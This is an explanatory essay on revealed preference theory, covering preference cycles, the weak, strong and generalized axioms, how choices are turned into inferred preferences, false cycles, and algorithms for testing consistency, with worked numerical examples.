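# Counting revealed-preference violations and preference cycles, and what they imply for inferring values from behaviour

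## Choices, preferences and utility: the background

Revealed preference theory is a branch of economics that infers what people prefer from what they choose. For example, a woman buys a bag of apples for £3 when a bag of pears costs £2. She could have bought the pears and kept a pound, so presumably she likes apples better. A week later the prices have swapped, and she buys the pears for £3 rather than the apples for £2. By the same reasoning, she likes pears better. No single ranking of apples and pears explains both choices, although each makes sense alone.

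She may have eaten enough apples by then. The inference assumes that her tastes did not change, and if they didn't, she cannot have chosen what she liked best on both days. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the large body of theory that extends this prohibition. Its general question is when an observer can interpret a record of choices as the pursuit of one stable ranking. The answer is obvious with two choices, but with fifty, a contradiction may run through a dozen purchases even though no two of them conflict, and finding it takes a procedure. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, credits the theory with giving "empirical meaning" to the economists' hypothesis of rationality, because it lets a list of purchases contradict a claim about what a consumer is trying to do.

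### Preferences and rankings

An *observation* records the options available to an agent and the one it chose. An *agent* is anything that chooses, including a household that shops as a unit. A *preference* is a comparison between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective, so an agent may prefer A to B whatever the merits of A and B in themselves. A *preference relation* consists of an agent's comparisons over a set of options, each of the form "A is at least as good as B". If A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, the agent strictly prefers A. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent.

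Economists usually require this relation to be complete and transitive. *Completeness* means that the agent can compare any two options, with ties allowed. *Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A relation with both properties is a ranking in the ordinary sense.

Philosophers have doubted both. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and this does not seem irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require completeness. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill in the gaps in their preferences without violating any other requirement, transitivity in particular. These gaps matter when inferring preferences from behaviour,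 because a person who has to choose will pick something even if they have no preference, and the choice will look like a preference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the case against transitivity with a Christmas ornament example from the philosopher George Schumm. Three boxes each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer notices only one difference between any two boxes: the red ball is nicer in box 1 than in box 2, the green ball is nicer in box 2 than in box 3, and the blue ball is nicer in box 3 than in box 1. So she prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. This is a *preference cycle*, a chain of preferences that returns to its starting point. It depends on differences too small to notice: the red ball in box 3 looks as good to her as the ones in boxes 1 and 2, even though she finds the one in box 1 nicer than the one in box 2.

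The best-known reply is that such a person can be exploited. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each improvement. If she starts with A, she will pay to swap it for C, then for B, then for A again, which leaves her with the original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument works only if she is always willing to pay something for the next swap, however much she has already lost, and critics dispute that assumption. Donald Davidson instead compared preference with length. He thought that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a measurement of length meant, and that the same was true of "preferred to".

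### Utility, and what it means to rationalise a record

A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers and equal numbers for ties. Only the order of the numbers matters. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 900, 5 and 0.1, and neither set measures pleasure.

When the number of options is finite, a utility function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. Dean (2015) restates this standard result for graduate students in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. If the relation is complete and transitive, a utility function can score each option by the number of options the agent ranks no higher than it. If the relation contains a cycle of strict preferences, no utility function exists, because A's score would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's, which would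 make A's score higher than itself.

A utility function *rationalises* a set of observations if every choice in the set maximises that function among the options then available. Taken literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a function that gives every option the same number rationalises any record, because an agent who is indifferent to everything cannot choose wrongly. Yet indifference can be a plausible explanation for choices that look inconsistent. In Dean's example, a buyer who does not care about the colour of a screwdriver's handle takes a red one on one occasion and a blue one on another, and it would be harsh to call this buyer irrational.

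For purchases, economists avoid this problem by assuming that near any combination of goods there is always another that the agent would like better. This assumption, called local non-satiation, holds for anyone who always wants a little more of something. Suppose the agent bought x when y cost strictly less. Some combination very close to y was better than y and still affordable. Since the agent chose x, x must be at least as good as that combination, so it is strictly better than y. This is why it mattered that the apples were the more expensive bag when the woman bought them. If the two bags had cost the same, indifference between them would have explained her choices.

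### Three kinds of record

The richest data come from purchases at known prices. A *bundle* is a list of quantities bought together, one for each good, so (1, 1, 2) means one unit of the first good, one of the second and two of the third. At the price list p, a bundle x costs p·x, the sum of each quantity times its price. The agent's *budget* contains every bundle that the agent could have afforded. Researchers often do not know the agent's income, so they treat the amount spent as the limit. A single purchase then ranks the chosen bundle at least as high as every bundle that would have cost no more.

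When an agent picks one option from a menu, no prices are involved. Complete records of such choices are impractical to collect for all but tiny sets, since ten options make 1,023 possible menus. Ties are also a problem, because the observer sees what the agent took but not what else would have done equally well. Without prices to break ties, the usual remedy is to assume there are none, which Dean admits is not ideal. The menu an observer writes down may also differ from the one the agent considered. Dean gives the example of a customer in a large wine shop, who almost certainly leaves without the bottle they would have liked best because they never came across it.

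A pairwise comparison is a choice from a menu of two. Ten options make only 45 pairs, so a researcher can often collect the full set. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. Each pair appears once, so no choice reverses another, but no ranking fits all three. If the person also had to choose from a menu of all three drinks, any choice would reverse one of the earlier ones, because each drink was rejected in one of the pairs.

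*Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) distinguishes local consistency, meaning that no choices directly reverse each other, from global coherence, meaning that a single ranking contains all the choices. The three drink choices are locally consistent but not globally coherent. Even a coherent record may fit more than one ranking. If the observer knows only that the person took tea over coffee and tea over cocoa, tea comes first, but coffee and cocoa could follow in either order.

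All three kinds of record can be drawn as points joined by arrows. For menus and pairs, each point is an option, and an arrow runs from the option the agent chose to each one it passed over. For purchases, each point is an observation, standing for the bundle bought, and an arrow runs from one observation to another if the second bundle was affordable when the agent bought the first. The arrows between the three drinks form a cycle.

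In *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, Boodaghians and Vetta draw two consumers with three purchases each. The first consumer's arrows run from purchase 3 to purchases 2 and 1, and from 2 to 1. These arrows form no loop, and the ranking 3, 2, 1 fits them. The second consumer has an arrow from 3 to 2 and another from 2 to 3, the same inconsistency as in the apples and pears example. Inconsistent choices therefore appear as loops, and computer scientists already have fast methods for finding loops in a network of arrows. Boodaghians and Vetta assume there are no ties. Where ties are possible, a loop shows inconsistency only if it contains at least one strict comparison, and the rule against such loops is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP.

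### From Samuelson to Varian

Most nineteenth-century economists took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. Around 1900 Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto attacked that view, Pareto because nobody could measure the quantity accurately, and preference began to replace it as the basic notion. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and relying on choices alone. His condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out direct reversals like the one with apples and pears. A consumer with well-behaved preferences always obeys it, but Samuelson left open whether every consumer who obeys it has such preferences.

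The weak axiom, which bans only direct reversals, turned out not to guarantee that a consumer is maximising preferences. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the ban to chains of any length and showed that a consumer whose demand obeys this strong axiom behaves exactly like one who maximises well-behaved preferences. Isaac observes in lecture notes from 2008 that it was trivial that maximisers obey the axiom, and that Houthakker's achievement was to prove the converse. In 1960 David Gale showed that the weak axiom does not imply the strong one by constructing a pattern of demand that obeys the first and breaks the second. Houthakker's result made a theory designed to do without utility equivalent to the theory of utility. Wong (2006), in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, reports general agreement among economists that the proof brought Samuelson's programme to a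 successful conclusion, though Wong himself thought the programme had failed.

Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the observer knows the consumer's whole demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. No one has such data. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, started instead from a finite list of purchases. His central theorem gives the exact condition under which some sensible utility function rationalises the list. The paper appeared in a journal in 1967, the date that later work cites. Readers found it difficult, and according to Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, W. Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Hal Varian in 1982 made the approach clearer and supplied complete proofs. Varian also contributed a fast algorithm for testing the condition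 and gave the name GARP to what Afriat had called cyclical consistency. Isaac considers Varian's paper the one most responsible for making the test popular.

### Three purchases

The calculations that follow use a small example from Kader (2026), *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, a paper about measuring how much money a trader could extract from an inconsistent consumer. In the example, a consumer shops three times for the same three goods, and the prices change between trips.

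| Observation | Bundle bought | Prices | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 = (1, 1, 2) | p1 = (2, 1, 4) | 11 |
| 2 | x2 = (1, 2, 1) | p2 = (2, 3, 1) | 9 |
| 3 | x3 = (1, 1, 3) | p3 = (2, 4, 3) | 15 |

To compare the purchases, an observer needs to know what each bundle would have cost on the other two trips. At the first price list, for instance, x2 would have cost 2×1 + 1×2 + 4×1 = 8. The same sum for every combination of prices and bundle gives nine figures:

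| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **at prices p1** | 11 | 8 | 15 |
| **at prices p2** | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| **at prices p3** | 12 | 13 | 15 |

Each row represents one shopping trip. The figures on the diagonal, 11, 9 and 15, are what the consumer spent, and the other figures in a row are what the bundles bought on the other two trips would have cost on that trip.

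## How choices become chains of preference: the inference rules

On the first trip the consumer spent 11 on x1, and x2 would have cost 8. To infer from these amounts what the consumer prefers, an observer has to assume something about how people choose. Economists use a handful of such assumptions as rules of inference, and each rule lets the observer draw more arrows between observations.

### The chosen option is at least as good as every available one

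The most basic rule is that the agent chose a best available option. If the agent chose x when y was on the menu or within the budget, x is at least as good as y. Economists then call x *directly revealed preferred* to y and write x R0 y.

For purchases, an observer can read these comparisons off the table of costs, one row at a time. On trip 1 the consumer spent 11, so x2 at 8 was affordable and x3 at 15 was not, which gives an arrow from 1 to 2 but none from 1 to 3. On trip 2 the consumer spent 9 and the other bundles would have cost 7 and 8, so arrows run from 2 to 1 and from 2 to 3. On trip 3 the consumer spent 15 and the others would have cost 12 and 13, so arrows run from 3 to 1 and from 3 to 2. Because x3 was too expensive on trip 1, we cannot infer directly from that trip whether the consumer prefers x1 or x3.

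The rule fails if the agent was not looking for the best option, for example because they took the first acceptable one. It also fails if the observer is wrong about what was available. *Identification and Failure Modes*, part of the documentation for PrefGraph, a software package that runs these tests, describes websites that choose which products to show. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a user will click on product A, and so never shows her product B. If she clicks on A and the analyst assumes that B was also on offer, the rule produces a preference for A over B that she never expressed.

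### It is strictly better than anything that cost less

A loop made only of ties is not a violation, so the observer needs some strict comparisons. These usually come from prices. If the agent chose x when y would have cost strictly less, x is strictly better than y, written x P0 y.

Local non-satiation, the assumption that some better bundle is always nearby, justifies this step. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2020) uses a nearby bundle that contains more of everything. On trip 1, one unit of every good cost 7 in total. Buying x2 would have left 3, enough for another three-sevenths of a unit of each good, but the consumer chose x1 instead. The same reasoning applies to the other four arrows, so all five are strict.

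The argument assumes that the agent could have spent the change on something. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example where this fails, using two goods sold only in whole units. A consumer buys one unit of the first good for 3 when the second costs 2, and later buys one unit of the second for 3 when the first costs 2. By the price rule, each good is strictly better than the other. But someone who likes the two goods equally and wants as many units as possible could have made both choices, because 3 was never enough for two units and the 1 left over from buying the cheaper good would have bought nothing.

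According to the survey, the remedy comes from Matthew Polisson and John Quah. A utility maximiser will not produce such loops if they can spend leftover money on at least one good that can be bought in any quantity, even one the observer does not record. The apples and pears were a fair example because the woman presumably had other uses for a pound.

### More of everything is better

Some menus contain no cheaper options. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry tested whether children choose consistently. Many of the participants had trouble with the arithmetic of staying within a budget, so the experimenters gave them eleven printed lists, each with three to seven combinations of juice boxes and bags of potato chips. Every combination on a list would have used up the same imaginary budget. Local non-satiation doesn't help here, because the better bundle it implies may not be on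 the list.

Harbaugh and colleagues therefore assumed that a bundle is strictly better than any bundle it *dominates*, meaning that it contains at least as much of every good and more of at least one. A choice then implies a preference for the chosen bundle over every other bundle on the list and over any bundle that a listed one dominates.

Suppose a child picks three juices and two bags of chips, (3, 2), from a list that also offers (2, 4). From another list, the child picks (2, 3) when (4, 2) is available. Neither list contains the bundle picked from the other, so the two picks can't be compared directly. But (2, 4) has the same juice as (2, 3) and an extra bag of chips, so it is better if more is always better. The child chose (3, 2) over (2, 4), so (3, 2) must be better than (2, 3). By the same reasoning, (2, 3) is at least as good as (4, 2), which is better than (3, 2), so (2, 3) must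 also be better than (3, 2), and no ranking allows both. If the experimenters had assumed only that more is never worse, the child could have been indifferent between all four bundles.

With ordinary budgets, this rule adds no arrows. Any bundle that an affordable bundle dominates costs less and is also affordable, so the price rule already applies to it. In the three purchases, for example, x3 is x1 plus one unit of the third good, and the price rule already gives the arrow from 3 to 1.

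The rule can detect more violations when "more" means something other than quantity. Dziewulski and colleagues consider a consumer who bets on two equally likely outcomes. A claim that pays 1 if the first outcome occurs costs 2, and a claim that pays 1 if the second occurs costs 1. The consumer spends 2 on one claim to the first outcome, though the same money would have bought a prize of 2 on the second at the same odds. The price rule can't find a violation in a single purchase, and perhaps the consumer is fond of the first outcome. But if we assume that a larger prize at the same odds is always better, this purchase is a violation.

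Such a violation shows a mistake only if the agent actually wanted more. A seven-year-old who can finish only two bags of chips may not want a fourth.

### Comparisons combine into chains

The chaining rule applies transitivity to the arrows. When a chain of one or more direct comparisons leads from x to y, economists call x *revealed preferred* to y and write x R y. If any link in the chain is strict, x is strictly better than y.

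In the three purchases, the arrows from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 form a chain, so x1 is strictly better than x3 even though no arrow runs directly from 1 to 3. This is odd, since x3 contains everything in x1 plus one more unit. An arrow also runs directly from 3 to 1, which closes the chain into a loop. There are shorter loops between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3.

Sometimes only chaining can reveal the problem. Aguiar and colleagues reproduce an example by Hans Keiding and Mich Tvede in which a consumer makes three purchases and spends 22 each time:

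| Observation | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of x1 | Cost of x2 | Cost of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 5) | x1 = (4, 1, 1) | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| 2 | (5, 4, 1) | x2 = (1, 4, 1) | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| 3 | (1, 5, 4) | x3 = (1, 1, 4) | 13 | 25 | 22 |

The consumer chose x1 when x2 was cheaper, x2 when x3 was cheaper, and x3 when x1 was cheaper. Any two of these purchases are consistent with each other, but all three together are not. Such a case requires at least three goods, because with only two goods, any record that contains a forbidden loop also contains one between just two purchases.

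Chaining assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, which the Christmas ornament buyer's were not. Aguiar and colleagues show that choices like those in the table can come from a person with several "selves", each of which cares about a different attribute. The person's preference between two bundles depends on which selves outvote the others. Such a person never reverses a choice between two bundles but can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Chains also spread errors, because a false arrow created by one wrongly entered price affects every chain that includes it.

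### The weak, strong and generalized axioms

The standard axioms of revealed preference differ in two ways: whether they use chains, and whether they allow for ties.

| | Direct comparisons only | Chains of any length |
|---|---|---|
| **Every choice is strict** | Weak axiom | Strong axiom |
| **Ties allowed: a choice is strict only over cheaper bundles** | Weak generalized axiom | Generalized axiom (GARP) |

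Under the weak axiom, if x R0 y and the two bundles differ, then y R0 x must not hold (EconPort, an economics teaching site). The strong axiom extends this rule to chains. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) also uses chains but allows for ties. Under its generalized axiom (GARP), if x R y, then y P0 x must not hold, so no preference cycle may contain a strict comparison. The weak generalized axiom applies this rule only to direct comparisons, so if x R0 y, then y P0 x must not hold.

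The blog post *Revealed preference WARP SARP and GARP* (2015) shows why ties matter. James sometimes buys a ham sandwich and sometimes a cheese one, and both cost $1.50. Each was affordable when he bought the other, so he violates the weak and strong axioms even though he just likes both equally. He doesn't violate the generalized axiom (GARP), because neither sandwich was cheaper than the other. Then the price of cheese rises to $1.75. If James doesn't mind which he eats, he should now buy ham and save the quarter. If he buys cheese anyway, his choice implies that he strictly prefers cheese, which contradicts his buying ham when both cost $1.50, so he now violates GARP too.

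Menus have no prices to break such ties. One solution, which Marcel Richter worked out in 1966, is to record every option the agent would have found acceptable and treat only the others as strictly worse. But the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable* points out that, on one interpretation, finding out what people would have accepted means looking inside their minds. A researcher who instead treats every rejected option as strictly worse will find a reversal whenever an indifferent person gives two different answers to the same question.

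The name "weak axiom" is used for two different conditions. Dziewulski and colleagues use it for the version that allows ties. PrefGraph's *Theoretical Foundations* in effect does the same when it ranks the strong axiom as stricter than GARP and GARP as stricter than the weak axiom. GARP is not stricter than the original weak axiom, because James, before the price rise, satisfies GARP and violates the original weak axiom. The consumer in the Keiding and Tvede example violates GARP and satisfies the original weak axiom. The strong axiom is the strictest of the four, so anyone who violates one of the others violates it too.

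### Optional rules of invariance

A researcher may also assume that a preference survives certain changes to both options. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, study this whole family of assumptions. Three well-known members are:

- *Homotheticity*: if x is at least as good as y, then any multiple of x is at least as good as the same multiple of y.
- *Independence*: if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so after the agent mixes both, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.
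- *Stationarity*: if one reward is at least as good as another, it remains so when both arrive later by the same amount of time.

Suppose someone takes two apples over one pear, and on another occasion takes two pears over four apples. These choices involve four different options, so they can't form a cycle on their own. But under homotheticity, doubling both options preserves the preference, so the first choice implies that four apples are better than two pears, which contradicts the second choice.

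Invariance can also settle comparisons that the agent never made. In an example from Caradonna and Chambers, a person prefers an apple tomorrow to a banana in two days, and an apple in two days to a banana tomorrow. The record doesn't compare an apple today with a banana today. Suppose the banana today were at least as good. By stationarity, the banana would also be at least as good as the apple if both came tomorrow or both came in two days. The apple tomorrow would then be better than the banana in two days, which would be at least as good as the apple in two days. That apple would be better than the banana tomorrow, which would be at least as good as the apple tomorrow. This loop contains strict preferences, so the apple today must be better. Caradonna and Chambers call the further comparisons that follow from adding one comparison its "knock-on effects".

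These effects can make a record inconsistent even when none of its arrows meet. Caradonna and Chambers imagine an agent choosing between plans that supply one fruit a day for ever. Let x and y be two such plans. The agent makes four choices:

- an apple followed by x, over a banana followed by y
- a banana followed by x, over an apple followed by y
- cherries followed by y, over a dragonfruit followed by x
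- a dragonfruit followed by y, over cherries followed by x

The eight plans are all different, so no two choices share a plan through which they could be chained. But if putting the same fruit at the front of two plans never changes which is better, then the reasoning used for the apple and the banana applies here too. The top two choices imply that x is better than y, and the bottom two imply that y is better than x.

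For some invariance rules, including homotheticity, it is enough to copy every arrow to all the pairs of options that the rule links to it, then look for loops. This works when the changes can come in any order, as doubling and then tripling a bundle gives the same result as tripling and then doubling it. Order does matter when fruit is added to the front of a plan, because adding an apple and then a banana gives a different plan from adding the banana first. In the fruit example, the copied arrows contain no loop despite the contradiction, and Caradonna and Chambers had to devise a more elaborate test to catch it.

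These rules are optional because sensible people break them. A household with homothetic tastes would spend the same share of its income on food whether it was rich or poor, as long as prices stayed the same. Many people would take £10 today over £11 tomorrow but prefer £11 in 31 days to £10 in 30, which violates stationarity.

### Counts are relative to rules

A new rule can add arrows or make existing ones strict, but it never removes any, so adding rules never lowers the number of violations in the same record. In the three purchases from Kader's paper, direct comparisons show that purchase 1 conflicts with purchase 2, and purchase 2 with purchase 3. Chaining these comparisons adds a conflict between 1 and 3, even though the purchases are the same.

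Loosening the rules has the opposite effect. Aguiar and colleagues give an example in which a consumer buys six units of good A when A costs 1 and B costs 2, and later buys two units of B when A costs 1 and B costs 3. The consumer spent 6 the first time, when the other bundle would have cost 4, and the second time both bundles cost 6. The first arrow is strict and the second may be a tie, so the record violates GARP. PrefGraph's *Tutorial 1* describes a more lenient test that counts only loops in which every arrow is strict, and this record passes it. Dziewulski and colleagues report that passing the lenient test corresponds to a form of approximate utility maximisation.

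It therefore makes little sense to compare two agents' violation counts unless the same inference rules produced both. Even then, the agent with more observations or longer menus has had more opportunities to form a cycle.

### False cycles

All of these rules assume that one agent made all the choices, that the agent's tastes stayed the same, that the observer describes the options as the agent saw them, and that the record includes all the relevant goods at the right prices. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a loop can appear even though nobody chose inconsistently.

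Three flatmates who share a shopping account can produce a loop by voting, even if each has a consistent ranking. Suppose one ranks muesli above oats above cornflakes, another ranks oats above cornflakes above muesli, and the last ranks cornflakes above muesli above oats. By two votes to one, they will buy muesli over oats, oats over cornflakes, and cornflakes over muesli. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand, tests often reject the idea that a household acts as a single agent, so economists have turned to models in which its members bargain with one another.

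Changing tastes are hard to rule out in a record covering several years. When children leave home, their parents may start to buy things they used to pass over, so that their new purchases contradict their old ones. PrefGraph's documentation suggests checking whether the violations cluster around one date and, if so, splitting the record there. Harbaugh and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting all eleven choices in one sitting. They told the participants that each would get the bundle they had chosen from just one of the lists, which gave them a reason to take every list seriously.

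Choices can look inconsistent when the descriptions of the options leave out something the agent cares about. A person who takes coffee over tea at breakfast, and tea over coffee at bedtime, will appear to reverse a preference if the record says only "coffee" and "tea". How much detail a description should contain is partly a philosophical question, but often the observer is simply wrong about which options the agent had. Many online shops do not log what they showed a customer, so analysts reconstruct the menu from the items the customer viewed before buying. Customers who browse widely then get longer menus, which create more arrows and more chances to look inconsistent.

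Missing information about stock has a similar effect. Suppose a shopper buys cheese at £4 when yoghurt costs £3. The next week yoghurt costs £4, cheese is listed at £3 but has sold out, and the shopper buys yoghurt. The record yields two strict arrows in opposite directions, although the shopper would have bought cheese both times.

Lumping products together can create a cycle even when no price has changed. Suppose cheese always costs £6, milk £1 and bread £2. In one month a household buys two cheeses and a loaf for £14. The next month it has less money, and buys one milk and three loaves for £7. These choices are consistent, since the household could not have afforded the first basket in the second month. But an analyst who groups cheese and milk as "dairy" will record two units of dairy at £6 each in the first month, and one unit at £1 in the second. At the first month's recorded prices,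 the second basket would have cost £12, less than the £14 the household spent. At the second month's recorded prices, the first basket would have cost £4, less than the £7 it spent, so the recorded choices form a cycle and violate GARP.

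## Testing GARP: finding cycles, and what a pass guarantees

A record violates GARP if its arrows form a loop that contains at least one strict comparison. With three purchases, an observer can check every possible loop by eye. Ten purchases can form more than a million loops, and the number grows exponentially from there, so listing them all is infeasible for a long record. Varian avoided listing them by using a test that depends only on whether any chain leads from one observation to another.

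### The matrix test

The test starts from a table of costs, like the one for the three purchases, and has three steps:

1. Draw a grid with a row and a column for each observation. Write 1 in row i, column j if xj would have cost no more than the agent spent on trip i, and 0 otherwise. The 1s are the direct comparisons.
2. Change a 0 to a 1 wherever a chain of direct comparisons leads from i to j. The completed grid is the *transitive closure*.
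3. Look for a *violating pair*: two observations i and j such that the closure has a 1 from i to j, and xi would have cost strictly less than the agent spent on trip j.

For step 2, Varian used a method that Stephen Warshall had published in 1962. The observer takes each observation k in turn and writes a 1 from i to j wherever the grid has a 1 from i to k and a 1 from k to j. After the round for observation 1, the grid includes every chain whose only intermediate stop is observation 1. After the round for observation 2, it includes every chain whose intermediate stops are 1, 2 or both, and after the last round it includes every chain. With n observations, each of the n rounds covers n² pairs, so the method takes about n³ steps.

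For the three purchases, the grid of direct comparisons has a single 0, because x3 was too expensive on trip 1:

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **from 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **from 2** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **from 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using observation 1 as a stepping stone adds no links. Using observation 2 adds a link from 1 to 3, because arrows run from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, so the 0 in that entry becomes a 1. The closure now links every observation to every other. Observations 1 and 3 violate GARP because a chain leads from 1 to 3, but x1 would have cost only 12 on trip 3, when the consumer spent 15. There are other violating pairs, but one is enough for the record to fail the test.

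*Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference in Stata* (Demetry, Hjertstrand and Polisson, 2020) provides this procedure as a command for the statistics program Stata, so economists can run it without writing any code.

### A faster test

Computing the closure takes most of the work, but a yes-or-no verdict doesn't require it. In *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma use *strongly connected components* instead. Two observations are in the same component if you can get from each to the other by following the arrows. An observation that shares no such connection with any other forms a component by itself. The record satisfies GARP if and only if no strict arrow has both ends in the same component.

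To see why, suppose a strict arrow runs from i to j inside a component. By definition, some chain of arrows leads back from j to i, so the strict arrow and the chain form a forbidden loop. Conversely, every forbidden loop lies entirely inside one component, including its strict arrow, because you can get from any point on a loop to any other by going round it. A strict arrow between two different components can't be part of a loop, because no chain leads back.

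Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds the components. It follows arrows from one observation to the next, numbering each observation as it goes. When it reaches one already numbered but not yet assigned to a component, it has found a loop, and it works backwards to find which observations belong together. The number of steps is proportional to the number of arrows, which is at most about n², so the whole test takes about n² steps. Talla Nobibon and colleagues circulated a first version in February 2012, thirty years after Varian's paper.

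For 1,000 observations, n³ is a billion and n² is a million. The practical saving is smaller, because the test also requires computing the table of costs. With 100 goods, that takes about 100 million multiplications, far more work than the search for components.

Talla Nobibon and colleagues also proved that no test of GARP can take fewer than about n log n steps. Their proof shows how to use any such test to check a list of whole numbers for duplicates. Each number on the list is given its own good and its own shopping trip. On the trip for the number 7, the consumer buys one unit of that number's good for 7.1, while every other good costs 0.1 less than its own number. Another good numbered 7 would have cost 6.9 and one numbered 8 would have cost 7.9, so arrows run from this trip only to trips for numbers up to 7. Arrows therefore run both ways between two trips only if their numbers are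 equal. A longer loop would also need equal numbers, since the numbers never rise along an arrow. The resulting record violates GARP exactly when the list contains a duplicate, and Andrew Yao had already proved, for a standard model of computation, that checking for duplicates takes at least about n log n steps. A test faster than n² may still exist.

### Finding an explicit cycle

A researcher who finds that a record is inconsistent will usually want to know which purchases conflict. Given a violating pair (i, j), the simplest method is to search outwards from i, one arrow at a time, until reaching j. This finds a shortest chain from i to j, and the strict arrow from j to i closes the loop. For the pair (1, 3), the loop is 1, 2, 3, 1. The consumer chose x1 when x2 was 3 cheaper, x2 when x3 was 1 cheaper, and x3 when x1 was 3 cheaper.

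PrefGraph computes the full closure, even though the component test would give the same verdict sooner, because finding the violating pairs requires it. For all but very short records, it then searches for chains only within components, and it stops after 1,000 loops. It also keeps only one loop for each set of observations, so the number of loops it lists can be lower than the number in the record.

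*Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) uses a method that needs no closure. You start at any observation and keep following strict arrows. If every observation has a strict arrow leading out of it, you eventually return to one you have already visited, because there are only n observations. The arrows you followed between the two visits form a forbidden loop. In the three purchases, the only arrow out of 1 leads to 2, and one of the arrows out of 2 leads back to 1. If you reach an observation with no strict arrow leading out, you stop without having found a loop, though there may still be one elsewhere. The proof of Afriat's theorem begins at such an observation.

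### Exact ties and rounding

The verdict can depend on whether two costs are exactly equal, and rounding errors can make equal costs look different. Suppose a pen costs £0.30 and pencils cost £0.10 each, and someone buys three pencils. Later a pen costs £1.50 and pencils cost £0.50 each, and the same person buys a pen. The pen and the three pencils cost the same on both days, so indifference explains both choices. But most software stores 0.1 as a binary fraction that is very slightly too large, and computes three times 0.1 as 0.30000000000000004. The pen then appears to have been cheaper on the first day, which makes that arrow strict. The arithmetic for the second day is exact and gives a tie, so the test finds a loop with one strict arrow and reports a false violation.

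PrefGraph avoids this by treating two costs as equal if they differ by at most one ten-billionth. An arrow still runs between the two purchases, but it is not strict.

A tolerance this small corrects only for rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Rounding in the data is a bigger problem. In the previous section's example of a consumer who bought six units of A and later two units of B, the violation depends on a tie, because both bundles cost exactly 6 the second time. If the real price of A was 1.004 and the shop's records rounded it to 1.00, six units would have cost more than 6, so the consumer could not have afforded them and the violation disappears. If the real price was 0.996, both arrows are strict, and the record fails even the lenient test that counts only loops of strict arrows. A researcher whose result depends on a tie should therefore check how precisely the prices were recorded.

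### When chains matter

The weak generalized axiom compares purchases only two at a time, so testing it doesn't require computing a transitive closure or strongly connected components. With two goods, data satisfy it exactly when they satisfy GARP. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, found a condition on prices and spending under which this holds for any number of goods.

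The test divides the prices on each trip by the amount spent on that trip, so that every budget becomes 1. Among any three trips, there must be one whose prices are no higher than some weighted average of the other two trips' prices for every good, or no lower than some such average for every good. If every set of three trips meets this condition, data that pass when trips are compared in pairs will also pass when longer chains are checked.

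Suppose the prices on trip 1 are no higher than an average of those on trips 2 and 3, and arrows run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. The arrow from 2 to 3 means that x3 would have cost at most 1 on trip 2, and it cost exactly 1 on trip 3. It would therefore cost at most 1 at any average of those two price lists, and so at most 1 at the prices of trip 1. This means x3 was affordable on trip 1, so an arrow runs from 1 to 3. Since another runs from 3 to 1, the longer loop contains a direct reversal. Cherchye and colleagues show that the same happens in the other cases and with longer loops.

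With two goods, any three trips meet the condition. On one of the trips, the price of good A lies between its prices on the other two, so some weighted average of those two trips' prices has the same price for A. The average price for B must be higher than, lower than or the same as B's price on the middle trip, and the condition holds in each case.

This argument fails with three goods. In the Keiding and Tvede example, the consumer spent the same amount on each trip, and each trip had the highest price for one good and the lowest for another. So no trip's prices could all be above, or all be below, an average of the other trips' prices.

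Because the condition involves only prices and spending, a researcher can check it without knowing what anyone bought. Cherchye and colleagues applied it to a Spanish survey that recorded eight observations of 15 goods for each of 1,585 households. It showed that chains could not have changed the test result for 69.34 per cent of the households. In British data covering 25 years and three broad categories of spending, only 2.39 per cent of the sets of three years failed the condition. But one failure is enough to allow a long loop. Cherchye and colleagues show that adding a single shopping trip to a record that meets the condition can allow a contradiction that runs through every observation and contains no shorter one.

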